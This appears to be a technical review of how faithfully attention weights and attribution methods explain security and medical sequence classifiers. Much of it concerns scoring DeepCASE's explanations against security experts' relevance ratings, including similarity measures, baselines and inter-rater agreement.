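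Gysel, Wüest and colleagues (2024), in *EagleEye*, trained a small transformer to recognise malicious programs from windows of 200 events. They displayed the weights from one attention head in the last layer for a sample of Raccoon Infostealer, a program that steals browser data. The sample had not been in the training set. The highest weights were on the launches of three programs that the malware had placed on the machine, followed by connections to two servers that attackers were using to control it. Seven of the top eight items were suspicious, and the other was the classification token, which the model adds to every sequence.

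This is encouraging, because most of the malware's events are routine. But the head may also attend to program starts in harmless software, and the display includes no benign sequence for comparison. Every window in this dataset also begins with a program start, and the descriptions of program starts are richer than those of other events because they encode the full command. The model has eight heads in each of four layers, and Gysel and colleagues do not say why they chose this head. They could have removed the three program starts and checked whether the model still classified the sequence as malicious.

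The weights also did not highlight a command that Gysel and colleagues describe as clearly suspicious, which the malware used to delete itself. They suggest that the training data contained too few attacks that misuse the computer's own tools. That would be a fault in the model, but the model may instead have used the command without this head showing it. Gysel and colleagues recommend that an analyst dismiss an alarm if most of the top ten events look benign. If the weights don't reflect what the model used, an analyst who follows this advice could dismiss a correct alarm.

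### Attribution methods on security models

Attribution methods that take the whole model into account are an obvious alternative if attention is unreliable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six such methods on four detectors: two for malicious Android apps, one for malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker, a recurrent network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) later compared eight methods on security tasks. Neither comparison included attention weights.

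Both studies used removal tests. Warnecke and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features in order and measured how much of the original score remained, so a lower remaining score is better. They also ran each method repeatedly on the same input and measured how much the top features overlapped. Bhusal and colleagues measured the correlation between a feature's attribution and the fall in probability when the feature changes, so a higher correlation is better. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units in each layer. Like LIME, SHAP and LEMNA fit a simple model to the outputs for many altered inputs.

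| Method | Score remaining, four detectors (Warnecke) | Score remaining, recurrent network (Warnecke) | Overlap between runs (Warnecke) | Correlation with effect (Bhusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.574 | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.625 | 1.000 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.571 | 0.353 | 0.217 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.856 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.764 | 0.289 | not tested |
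| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.869 | 0.279 | 0.171 |

Integrated gradients did best overall in both comparisons. The plain gradient did poorly on the recurrent network and had the lowest correlation in the last column. Errors in the gradient may therefore explain some of the disagreement that Jain and Wallace found earlier between attention and the gradient in a recurrent network.

LIME matched integrated gradients on the recurrent network, but more than half of its top features typically changed when Warnecke and colleagues ran it again, so an analyst could open the same alert twice and see different explanations. Methods like LIME also struggle to explain benign labels, because they need some of the altered inputs to get the opposite label, and deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For one of the Android detectors, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their altered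 versions labeled malicious. For the rest, the method could return an explanation of all zeros.

Warnecke and colleagues also found detectors that relied on the wrong features. The PDF detector depended heavily on JavaScript, which is reasonable because JavaScript occurred in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the benign ones, though an attacker could avoid it. But the explanations also included the number of boxes in US letter size, which has no obvious connection with security. For VulDeePecker, they highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs. The detectors' scores fell quickly when the features that integrated gradients ranked highest were removed, so these odd explanations probably describe fairly accurately what the detectors had learned, and more sensible-looking ones would have hidden the fault.

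In Bhusal and colleagues' example from system logs, different explanation methods gave conflicting results about what the detector used. They trained DeepLog, a recurrent network that predicts the next log event from the previous ten, on the public HDFS logs that van Ede and colleagues also used. They then applied several explanation methods to one anomalous sequence. The plain gradient and two related methods gave the most credit to the first event, a routine message about receiving a block of data. Other methods scored that event as evidence against an anomaly. Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion (which replaces one event at a time with a neutral value) favoured a message that a process was terminating. Another method, DeepAID, left the ten earlier events alone and replaced the event that followed them, an exception, with a normal one. It therefore identified what should have happened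 next rather than which earlier events the detector used.

One sequence can't show which method is right. Bhusal and colleagues asked a security expert, who was surprised by the credit given to the first event, but that surprise is evidence about how plausible the explanation is. Removal tests on this sequence would have been better evidence of which method described DeepLog correctly. Bhusal and colleagues also confuse plausibility with correctness in their overall ratings. Occlusion had the third-highest correlation with the measured effects, at 0.676, but they gave it the lowest rating, partly because its explanations looked poor.

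*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a more recent method that scores groups of features together. EXP-SEC first isolates the network packets that probably caused an alert. It then scores the groups, which may overlap, and translates the result into terms that analysts use. It did better than an earlier system, xNIDS, on measures designed for groups, but about the same on removal tests and stability for single features. Scoring groups makes sense for cases like the phishing chain, but these results don't suggest that EXP-SEC is more accurate than xNIDS about which individual features matter.

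### Medical records

A patient's history is also a series of events at irregular intervals, and attention has been popular in medical models for much the same reason as in security. The best-known example, *RETAIN* (2016), predicts heart failure from past visits, using one set of attention weights for the visits and another for the diagnoses and treatments within them. Its data covered 14 million visits by 263,000 patients.

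Later papers often judged such weights by whether they made medical sense. *Learning Hierarchical Representations of Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2019) lists the types of event that received the most attention when a model predicted death. "Family Communication" was among them, with a median score of 0.95, and the paper suggests that doctors might overlook it. The event probably scored highly because staff speak to the family when they already expect the patient to die. It could then be a very good predictor, and its weight could be faithful to the model, even if the conversation had no effect on the patient's survival. In that case, a doctor who took the list as a guide to causes would be misled.

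*Time-Guided High-Order Attention Model of Longitudinal Heterogeneous Healthcare Data* (2019) compares how several attention models ranked one patient's diagnoses. The proposed model ranked acidosis and a history of kidney tumours near the top, which the paper calls reasonable because both have high death rates. Two simpler models produced clearly different rankings, and the paper concludes that they missed some relations in the data. But the models may have used different evidence, and each ranking could be accurate for its own model. Without a removal test, the disagreement doesn't show which model or explanation is wrong. In 2021, the survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* warned against reading attention directly as an event's contribution to a medical prediction.

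*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) supports a more limited use of attention. It tested several methods on hospital records, and the most consistently faithful was one that weights the attention maps by their gradients. The experiments on text also found that multiplying attention weights by gradients usually improved on the weights alone. On the hospital records, the method was about as faithful as integrated gradients and roughly 15 times faster, which would matter to a security team with thousands of alerts a day. Adding attention layers to recurrent models did not make their predictions worse, so a developer could add them just to use this method.

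The explanation methods TimeX, TimeX++ and ExtremalMask were designed for measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a continuous heart trace. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) adapted them to irregular medical events, where all three were about as faithful as random rankings. Security alerts are also irregular, so a method's success on regular measurements is weak evidence that it will work on alerts.

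### Planting the cause

Real logs and medical records leave some doubt about what the true cause was and whether the model used it. Researchers can reduce both doubts by planting the cause themselves. For example, they could take normal HDFS sequences, replace one randomly chosen event in half of them with an event type that occurs nowhere else, and train a detector to tell the two halves apart. Replacing an event, rather than adding one, keeps the sequence lengths unchanged, so the detector can't tell the halves apart by counting events.

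If the detector is nearly always right on new sequences, it must be using the planted event, since nothing else distinguishes the halves. An explanation that ranks this event low is then wrong about the detector. If the detector is right only half the time, it has not learned the signal, and leaving the event out is not an error in the explanation. These two failures are easier to tell apart here than in the tests on real logs.

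Researchers could use the same design to imitate harder cases. They could plant two events, either of which is enough for the label, and check whether an explanation shows both. Or they could make the label depend on two events occurring together, as in the phishing chain, and put each event alone in some of the normal sequences. A detector that got those sequences right would have to use the combination. Researchers could then check whether its attention weights were high on both events or only one.

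## How to score an explanation against an expert's ratings

Planted causes exist only in experiments, and security teams rarely have a forensic record for every alert. An evaluator can instead ask an analyst which earlier events mattered and compare the answer with the attention weights. This comparison measures whether the explanation is plausible to the analyst, but not whether it is faithful to how the classifier reached its output.

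### From ratings to a score

The analyst rates the relevance of each event in the context from 0 to 1, as the expert did for Teuwen and colleagues. The evaluator then adds up the ratings for each event type, as DeepCASE does with its attention weights. If the analyst rates three beaconing events at 1 each, beaconing gets a total of 3.

Teuwen and colleagues compared such totals with DeepCASE's by cosine similarity. If m_1 to m_k are the model's totals for k event types and r_1 to r_k are the rater's, the formula is

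cos(m, r) = (m_1r_1 + … + m_kr_k) / (√(m_1² + … + m_k²) × √(r_1² + … + r_k²))

Ratings and attention weights are never negative, so the result runs from 0, when the two vectors have no event type in common, to 1, when their totals are in the same proportions.

Three invented experts rate each event in the DeepCASE paper's series of beaconing and cryptocurrency events as 0 or 1. Anna gives a 1 only to the beaconing, Ben to the mining-pool logins and the BitCoinMiner detection, and Carla to the beaconing and the logins.

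| | Beaconing | Mining-pool login | BitCoinMiner | BitTorrent | FlyStudio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCASE | 0.967 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Equal weights | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Anna | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For DeepCASE and Carla, the numerator is 0.967 × 3 + 0.019 × 4 = 2.977. The square roots are 0.967 for DeepCASE and 5 for Carla, so the score is 2.977 / (0.967 × 5) = 0.62. The same calculation gives the other scores.

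| Cosine similarity with | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCASE | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Equal weights | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

DeepCASE's explanation scores as perfect or almost worthless depending on which expert rates it. Carla's 0.62 is weak evidence for the explanation, because her ratings agree much more closely with equal weights, which do not distinguish relevant events from irrelevant ones. Equal weights do well because Carla marked seven of the ten events.

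### Where cosine similarity misleads

Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions of the ratings. If Anna had rated each beaconing event 0.1 instead of 1, the score would still be 1.00, even though she would have meant that hardly anything in the context mattered. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) uses the same formula to compare two relevance vectors from a model, and counts ignoring scale as an advantage because the total relevance varies with the attribution method. Some adjustment for scale is unavoidable here too, since ten attention weights sum to 1 and ten ratings can sum to anything from 0 to 10. But Anna's low total would be useful information about the alert, so an evaluator should report it separately.

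If the rater marks nothing, the formula divides by zero, so *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), which applies cosine similarity to written reasons, defines it only for non-zero vectors. An analyst may well find nothing relevant in the context of a false alarm, but attention weights can't represent that. The evaluator has to decide how to handle such alerts. Suppose raters mark nothing for 30 alerts out of 100, and the other 70 average 0.80. Leaving out the 30 gives 0.80, and counting them as zeros gives 0.56. Either figure is valid, but readers need to know which one is reported.

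The opposite problem occurs when all the events in a context have the same type. Each vector then has a single non-zero entry, so the score is 1 for any weights, as long as the rater marked at least one event. For example, the score is 1 even if the rater marked only the oldest of ten beaconing events and the model put nearly all its attention on the newest. An average that includes many such alerts is a poor measure of the explanations.

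Scores also tend to be high by chance when there are only a few types. If there are two types and each vector points in a random direction between "all on one" and "all on the other", the average cosine similarity is 8/π², or 0.81. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects cosine similarity for the opposite reason, that random vectors with very many entries are nearly perpendicular. That objection is weak for DeepCASE because, although its vectors may have hundreds of entries, a context of ten events contains at most ten types, and every other entry is zero for both the model and the rater.

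Repeated events can dominate the score. For example, a context might contain nine port scans, which an expert rates 0.3 each, and one malware detection, rated 1. Summed by event type, the ratings are 2.7 and 1. An explanation that puts all its weight on the port scans scores 0.94, and one that puts all its weight on the malware detection scores 0.35, although the expert considered the malware detection the most relevant event. If the evaluator used the expert's highest rating for each type instead of the sum, the scores would be 0.29 and 0.96. Sums match the way DeepCASE works, but they may not match what the expert meant, so it is worth computing the score both ways.

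The evaluator also needs a rule for DeepCASE's "NO CONTEXT" placeholder, because it contains no event for an expert to rate. In the benign cluster described earlier, the average attention was 47.95% on the placeholder, 42.70% on the unusual JA3 fingerprint and 7.91% on an unusual user agent string. If an expert marked only the fingerprint, this explanation would score 0.66 if the evaluator kept the placeholder and 0.98 if they removed it.

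### Other measures

Several other measures could replace cosine similarity. The table shows five of them, computed on Carla's ratings, with cosine similarity in the first row for comparison. For the two marked "lower is better", the evaluator first divides Carla's ratings by their sum.

| Measure | What it tells the evaluator | DeepCASE | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Whether the totals are in similar proportions | 0.62 | 0.94 |
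| L1 distance (lower is better) | How much relevance would have to move to make the totals match | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's τ, adjusted for ties | Whether pairs of event types are in the same order | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Overlap of the top two types | Whether a short list would contain the same types | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision-recall area | Whether marked events rank above unmarked ones | 0.84–0.88 | 0.70 |
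| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | How easily one could tell the two distributions apart | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Equal weights score better than DeepCASE on four measures, worse on one and the same on one. DeepCASE has the higher precision-recall area because that measure treats the ten events individually, so equal weights gain nothing from the number of logins, and because it uses only the order of the events' weights. DeepCASE gave each login less than half a percent of the attention, but this still ranked the logins above some of the unmarked events.

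L1 distance is the easiest of these to interpret for DeepCASE, which already uses it to form clusters. Carla's ratings are 1.10 away from DeepCASE's totals, so 55% of the attention would have to move to match them.

Kendall's τ can give too much weight to trivial differences, as it could have in Jain and Wallace's comparisons. Ben rated the BitCoinMiner detection above BitTorrent, but DeepCASE put it below, by 0.0043 to 0.0050. Kendall's τ counts this against DeepCASE as much as its ranking of the miner below beaconing, where the gap is 0.96. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with a seven-word sentence. Two methods both give nearly all the credit to "great" but rank the other six words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ between the two methods is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers fit a straight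 line, is 0.99.

Jukić and colleagues therefore prefer Pearson's correlation, which gave higher agreement between attribution methods on all their datasets. The toy sentence is a better argument for it, because the two coefficients have different scales and a higher number isn't necessarily more accurate. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to evaluate translation metrics, recommends reporting both coefficients when the order and the straight-line relationship are important. Pearson's correlation must still be compared with a baseline, since with Carla's ratings it is 0.47 for DeepCASE and almost 1 for equal weights. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) points out that it also becomes unstable when one of the vectors is nearly constant, which would happen if an expert rated everything about the same.

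Ties are also a problem for τ. Experts will often rate most events 0, which leaves those events tied. Anna's ratings never contradict DeepCASE's ranking, but she has a four-way tie where DeepCASE has four different totals, so her adjusted τ is only 0.63. Carla's is almost as high, at 0.60, even though she disagrees with DeepCASE about which type comes first.

Overlap of the top few events is closest to how people use explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who worked with attribution methods. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. All but one said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. The same caution applies to comparing a share of attention with a rating from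 0 to 1. The paper defines "feature agreement" as the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Its stricter "rank agreement" also requires the features to be in the same positions. DeepCASE and Carla have the same top two types in the opposite order, so their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0. The choice of k matters a great deal when contexts are short. With five types, a random choice of two would have an expected overlap of 0.4, and the top five would always match.

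The precision-recall area comes from work on highlighted text. Precision is the share of highlighted events that the expert marked, and recall is the share of marked events that the explanation highlighted. The evaluator highlights events one at a time, starting with the highest weight, records the precision each time a marked event is added, and averages those values. DeepCASE has a range in the table because two logins and the FlyStudio event have the same weight. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts in which people marked the words that justified a label, uses this area for methods that score every word and F1 for methods that only select words. The standard calculation needs yes-or-no marks, so the evaluator must choose a cut-off to convert ratings such as 0.4. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) instead gives each word a degree of relevance based on how many annotators agreed on it.

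Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jain and Wallace used to compare sets of attention weights, treats the attention weights and the expert's ratings as probability distributions. It is safer here than the related Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite in one direction whenever the expert gives a zero to an event with a nonzero attention weight.

An explanation that scores best on one of these measures can score worse on another, even if the evaluator knows exactly what experts think. Suppose 60% of analysts would mark only event A and 40% only event B. Putting all the weight on A gives an average L1 distance of 0.80 and an average cosine similarity of 0.60. Splitting the weight 60 to 40 gives 0.96 and 0.72, which is worse on distance but better on cosine similarity. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) reports the same difficulty in predicting where people look in pictures. No single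 map does well on every measure, even with full knowledge of where people look. Evaluators should therefore choose the measure that fits their purpose before they see any scores.

### Baselines

One baseline gives every event equal weight, which shows how high an explanation can score without singling out any events. If the evaluator compares individual events instead of totals, and the expert rates k of n events 1 and the rest 0, this baseline has a cosine similarity of √(k/n) with the expert's ratings. That is 0.55 when the expert marks three of ten events and 0.84 when the expert marks seven.

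A second baseline puts all the weight on the most recent event. The last event in the example is beaconing, so this rule scores 1.00 with Anna, 0.00 with Ben and 0.60 with Carla. These scores are all within 0.02 of DeepCASE's, so comparisons with these experts on this series can't show that DeepCASE's network found anything more than the latest event.

An event-frequency baseline ignores the individual alert and scores each event type by how common it is in the whole dataset, for example by giving rare types more weight. Experts may also tend to mark rare types, in which case a model that had learned only to favor those types would match their ratings fairly often. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) includes a similar lower bound for predicting eye movements, based on where people tend to look in any picture.

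Shuffling the model's own weights among the events keeps them just as uneven but removes any connection with particular events. Averaged over all possible orders, DeepCASE's shuffled weights score 0.45 with Anna, 0.61 with Ben and 0.74 with Carla. The real weights do better than the shuffled ones with Anna and worse with Ben and Carla.

Eye-movement research shows how much baselines can change the interpretation of a score. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) scored several simple predictions of where people looked in 300 pictures, each viewed by 39 people. "Overlap" in the table is 1 minus half the L1 distance.

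| Prediction | Overlap | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Where people looked in another picture | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| A blob in the centre of every picture | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Where one other person looked in this picture | 0.38 | 0.53 |

An overlap of 0.33 is therefore no better than chance. The blob also had a higher overlap than a real person's eye movements, because one person looks at only a few places and overlap heavily penalises missed places. The person scored higher on correlation. An attention model that spreads its weight could likewise get a higher overlap than one that picks out the right event.

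### Agreement between raters

Most evaluators use the agreement between experts as the level an explanation should reach. This level is useful only if it is well above the baselines. The average cosine similarity between Anna, Ben and Carla's ratings is 0.46. DeepCASE averages 0.55 with the three experts, but shuffled weights average 0.60 and equal weights 0.76. When experts disagree, an explanation that gives a little weight to every input can be closer to each expert than the experts are to one another.

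A chance-corrected coefficient makes weak agreement easier to see. Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between raters on the same event, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings paired at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. For ratings between 0 and 1, disagreement is usually the squared difference, which for Anna, Ben and Carla is 1 when two of them differ and 0 when they don't. Ten events and three pairs of experts give 30 comparisons, of which 16 are disagreements, so D_o is 0.533. The experts gave 15 ones and 15 zeros in total, so two ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 15 × 15 / (30 × 29) = 0.517. Alpha is therefore −0.03. The cosine similarity of 0.46 hid the fact that these experts agree no more than chance would predict.

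The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between events rather than from differences between raters or noise. If one analyst always rates events 0.2 lower than another, the versions that measure absolute agreement fall, but those that measure consistency stay at 1. Consistency is enough if the evaluator cares only about which events stand out.

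It would be a mistake to enter the model into these coefficients as an extra rater. Ten attention weights always average 0.1, whereas Carla's ratings average 0.7, and a coefficient for absolute agreement would treat that difference in scale as disagreement. A better way to place the model between chance and the experts is

(model's score − baseline) / (agreement between raters − baseline)

Bylinskii and colleagues used a similar adjustment to compare different measures. If a model scored 0.70, shuffled weights scored 0.60 and the raters scored 0.80 against each other, the model would be halfway from chance to human agreement, a ratio of 0.5. In the earlier example, the raters' 0.46 is below the shuffled weights' 0.60, so the ratio would be meaningless.

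### Near-duplicate alerts

One attack can set off dozens of alerts with almost the same context, and an explanation that suits one of them will usually suit the rest. Treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. A standard approximation for the number of independent alerts that a sample is worth is

n / (1 + (s − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of alerts, s is the number per attack and ρ is the correlation between scores within an attack. For 500 alerts from 20 attacks, with a correlation of 0.5, the result is 500/13, or about 38. An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow by a factor of 3.6.

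Evaluators can avoid this by resampling whole attacks instead of single alerts. They draw 20 attacks at random with replacement, calculate the average score, repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains 95% of the averages. They should do the same for the difference between the model and each baseline, because that difference shows whether the weights are informative. With very few attacks, even this range is rough.

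### Designing the rating form

The word "relevant" is too vague for a rating form. Anna may have marked the events that resembled the alert, and Ben may have marked those that suggested the machine was compromised. If so, they answered different questions, and their disagreement is not evidence about their expertise. Raters could instead score how much each event supports their decision about the alert, from 0 (the decision would be the same without the event) to 1 (the event would nearly justify the decision alone). The form needs a separate column for whether the attack caused the event.

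Raters also need to know whether to mark every relevant event or just enough to justify the decision. Most of the human markings in ERASER are sufficient but not complete. If Ben stopped marking after he found the miner, an explanation that also highlighted the logins would score lower for including events he would have accepted.

The rating form should give experts information that matches what the evaluator wants to test. The experts in Teuwen and colleagues' study saw only the alert messages that DeepCASE received, though they could use their own experience to interpret them. That makes the comparison fair to the model, but an analyst at work could also look up the domain or inspect the file, and might then give different ratings.

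The form should include a box for "no earlier event is relevant", separate from "cannot tell" and from a blank answer. The experts in that study had the most difficulty with these cases, where it was unclear how to distribute attention over irrelevant events. With the box, raters don't have to invent a ranking, and an evaluator can report these alerts as a group and check which events the model highlighted in them.

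Raters should not see the model's weights until they have finished. An analyst who has just read that beaconing received 97% of the attention may look for reasons to agree, and the score would then partly measure the model's influence on the rater. Afterwards, the evaluator can show the analyst the explanation and ask whether she accepts it. Carla might accept beaconing alone as sufficient even though she also marked the logins. She should also judge some shuffled explanations, without knowing which they are, to check whether she accepts those just as often.

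## The study that compared DeepCASE's explanations with security experts

Teuwen and colleagues presented their comparison of DeepCASE with expert ratings at a security workshop in Venice in the summer of 2025. The work grew partly out of *DeepDive*, a 2024 master's thesis by Baggen, one of the four authors. The researchers mainly studied whether label imbalance, a large difference in how often the labels occur, made DeepCASE's labels and explanations worse. They needed experts only to assess the explanations.

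### Ten attacks among 24.5 million alerts

The data came from a working SOC that monitored an educational institution, including servers, office computers and people's own devices. Over about five weeks in spring 2022, 489 Suricata rules raised 24.5 million alerts involving roughly 1,300 machines. None of these alerts belonged to a real incident, so Teuwen and colleagues used a version of the data with replayed traffic from ten successful attacks, which raised another 616 alerts. The replays came from an experiment in *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) that required successful attacks to test a procedure for analysts.

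The labels are unusually reliable because the attacks were replayed, and Teuwen and colleagues also checked all 616 alerts by hand. But the alerts come from only ten attacks. If scores within an attack had a correlation of 0.5, then by the approximation given earlier for near-duplicate alerts, the 616 alerts would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

About one in 40,000 alerts was an incident alert. To vary this share, Teuwen and colleagues made three more datasets by switching off noisy rules, which is how SOCs commonly tune their detectors. Two of the datasets, called light and moderate tuning here, used successive versions of the SOC's own rule filter. For the third, heavy tuning, they took filters that the SOC had used on single machines and applied them to every machine. Heavy tuning removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts and kept the attack alerts.

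They used the first 1% of each dataset to choose DeepCASE's settings, the next 20% or so to train it and the rest to test it. All the attacks fell in the test period, so the training data would have contained no incidents. To fix this, they copied randomly chosen incident alerts into the training data until incidents were about equally common in both parts. That works out at about 150 alerts that were in both the training and the test data. Teuwen and colleagues accept that this may inflate the results for incidents, but argue that the comparison between datasets is still fair because it happens in all of them. They did copy about the same number of alerts in each dataset, but the copying may not have helped DeepCASE equally in each.

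### The effect of imbalance on the labels

The table gives the average results of five runs on each dataset. "Sent to an analyst" counts the non-incident alerts that DeepCASE left unclassified or wrongly labelled as incidents.

| Rule tuning | Incidents in test data | Incident alerts left unclassified | Incident alerts labelled correctly | Non-incident alerts sent to an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
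| None | 1 in 31,500 | 99.2% | 0.3% | 104,316 |
| Light | 1 in 5,500 | 98.4% | 0.5% | 192,843 |
| Moderate | 1 in 355 | 45.7% | 54.3% | 23,912 |
| Heavy | 1 in 128 | 28.3% | 71.7% | 11,703 |

Without tuning, DeepCASE labelled only about five of the 615 incident alerts in each run, and got three of the five wrong. An analyst would still have seen the unclassified incident alerts, but mixed in with more than 100,000 others. Light tuning removed over 80% of the non-incident alerts from the data but nearly doubled the number of alerts that DeepCASE sent to an analyst. With heavy tuning, about one in 20 of the alerts needing a person's attention was an incident, compared with one in 171 without tuning.

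To test whether imbalance was the cause, Teuwen and colleagues built control datasets that changed other properties, such as the number of alerts, the number of event types and the variety of contexts. They then fitted a regression to 80 runs to predict a version of F1 that counts an unclassified incident as a success, because an analyst will look at it, and an unclassified non-incident as an error. Label imbalance had a standardised coefficient of −1.03, and the next largest was −0.04, for the variety of contexts.

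The gap is large, but the 80 runs cover only 16 datasets, so the confidence interval for label imbalance (−1.04 to −1.02) is probably too narrow. The regression also leaves out imbalance among event types, because it was too closely correlated with the other variables. Teuwen and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may account for some of the effect.

One control is easier to interpret than the regression. It removed non-incident series at random, regardless of which rules were noisy, until the dataset was as small as after light, moderate or heavy tuning. This left 99.0%, 50.7% and 27.2% of incident alerts unclassified, almost the same shares as with the tuning itself. For the labels, it seems to matter little which non-incident alerts are removed, as long as enough are. However, the random removal also reduced the variety of the data, which Teuwen and colleagues think made the task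 easier.

### New settings for every dataset

The gain from heavy tuning also depended on new settings. Teuwen and colleagues searched for the best settings for each dataset, then repeated the runs with DeepCASE's original settings. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A classifier that labeled every alert a non-incident would score about 0.5.

| Rule tuning | Macro F1, settings chosen for the dataset | Macro F1, original settings |
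|---|---|---|
| None | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| Light | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| Moderate | 0.802 | 0.754 |
| Heavy | 0.854 | 0.447 |

A SOC that tuned its rules heavily and left DeepCASE as it was might therefore have got no benefit in classification.

The new settings also weaken the link between the explanation and the label. DeepCASE's original limit for treating two series as neighbours was a 5% shift in attention, but the limits chosen here are between 37.5% and 50%. With heavy tuning, a series with all its attention on a domain visit would be a neighbour of one that split its attention equally between a domain visit and a port scan. An analyst who saw the attention totals for one series would learn little about why it shared a label with the other.

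The minimum probability for the event that occurred also fell, from 0.2 to 0.05, the lowest value in the search. DeepCASE still left nearly every incident alert in the unfiltered data unclassified. One possible reason is that a cluster in that data needed at least 50 series, compared with five in the tuned datasets, so the roughly 150 copied incident alerts could form few clusters of their own. This can't be the whole reason, because DeepCASE did hardly better on the lightly tuned data, where a cluster needed only five.

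### What the experts rated

An expert from the SOC rated the relevance of every event in the hundreds of contexts of the incident alerts. A second expert from the same SOC independently rated a random 11% of the contexts. The table gives the cosine similarities between DeepCASE and the first expert, and between the two experts.

| Cosine similarity | DeepCASE and first expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
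| Identical vectors | About 25% | About 40% |
| High | About 50% at 0.75 or more | More than 60% above 0.8 |
| Low | About 30% at 0.25 or less (unfiltered data) | About 20% below 0.4 |

DeepCASE's explanations usually matched the expert's judgment more closely on the tuned datasets than on the unfiltered one, and heavy tuning seemed to work better than light tuning. Teuwen and colleagues conclude that tuning helps DeepCASE give correct explanations. They base this on plots of the distributions and don't report average similarities or margins of error. With only ten attacks, a better result on one or two could shift a curve noticeably.

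The identical vectors deserve some suspicion. DeepCASE's weights are never zero, so they can't exactly match ratings that give some types of event a zero. "Identical" presumably means too close to 1 to tell apart on the plot. DeepCASE could achieve that by putting nearly all its attention on the one type that the expert marked, which would be a real success. But it would also automatically get a perfect score on any context with only one type of event. The ten attacks raised an average of 62 alerts each, and some attacks probably set off the same rule many times in a row, which would produce such contexts. Teuwen and colleagues don't report how many contexts had only one type of event.

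### Two verdicts on the same ratings

In an appendix, Teuwen and colleagues call the first expert's ratings "a good baseline" for which events should receive attention. In the discussion, they note that the two experts agreed with each other about as much as DeepCASE agreed with the first expert, and write that "we cannot draw strong conclusions" about whether the explanations are correct.

The appendix's verdict is reasonable for most contexts, where the experts gave similar ratings. But in about a fifth of the sample, the similarity between their ratings was below 0.4. Because the first expert's ratings served as the truth, DeepCASE would have scored below 0.4 on all of those contexts even if it had copied the second expert exactly. A low score is therefore not enough to call an explanation incorrect, but Teuwen and colleagues do so for the lowest-scoring 30% of the unfiltered data. The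 more cautious verdict in the discussion is better.

"About as much" slightly overstates DeepCASE's results. The thresholds in the table differ, but some comparisons are still possible. On unfiltered data, 30% of DeepCASE's scores were at most 0.25, so at least 30% were below 0.4, compared with 20% for the experts. Half of DeepCASE's scores reached 0.75, so at most half reached 0.8, compared with over 60% for the experts. The experts also had more identical vectors.

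They may still be due to chance, because the second expert's sample was small. If the full set had one context for each of the 616 alerts, 11% would be about 68 contexts. With the same assumed correlation within attacks, these would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

Equal agreement would have been hard to interpret anyway. It might mean that DeepCASE picks out relevant events about as well as a second expert, or that many contexts were so repetitive that almost any explanation would have scored well. A model and an expert can also have the same average agreement with a third party while making quite different mistakes.

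### When no earlier event was relevant

The experts had the most trouble with contexts that contained no relevant event. There must have been at least a few of these, because the first alert of each attack has no earlier alert from the same attack in its context.

In such a case, an expert who gives every event the same low rating agrees perfectly with equal attention weights, while an expert who picks the least irrelevant event may disagree with everyone. Teuwen and colleagues don't say how many contexts were like this or how they handled ratings that were all zero.

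This affects how much to trust the ratings. If most of the serious disagreements between the experts came from these contexts, the experts would agree well on the rest, and DeepCASE's low scores there would be better evidence against it. If the disagreements were spread over all kinds of context, the ratings would be an unreliable standard throughout. Some disagreement is to be expected even when there are relevant events. Kersten and colleagues describe first-line analysts' work as based mainly on tacit knowledge, with methods that can differ greatly from person to person.

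### Explanations for alerts without a label

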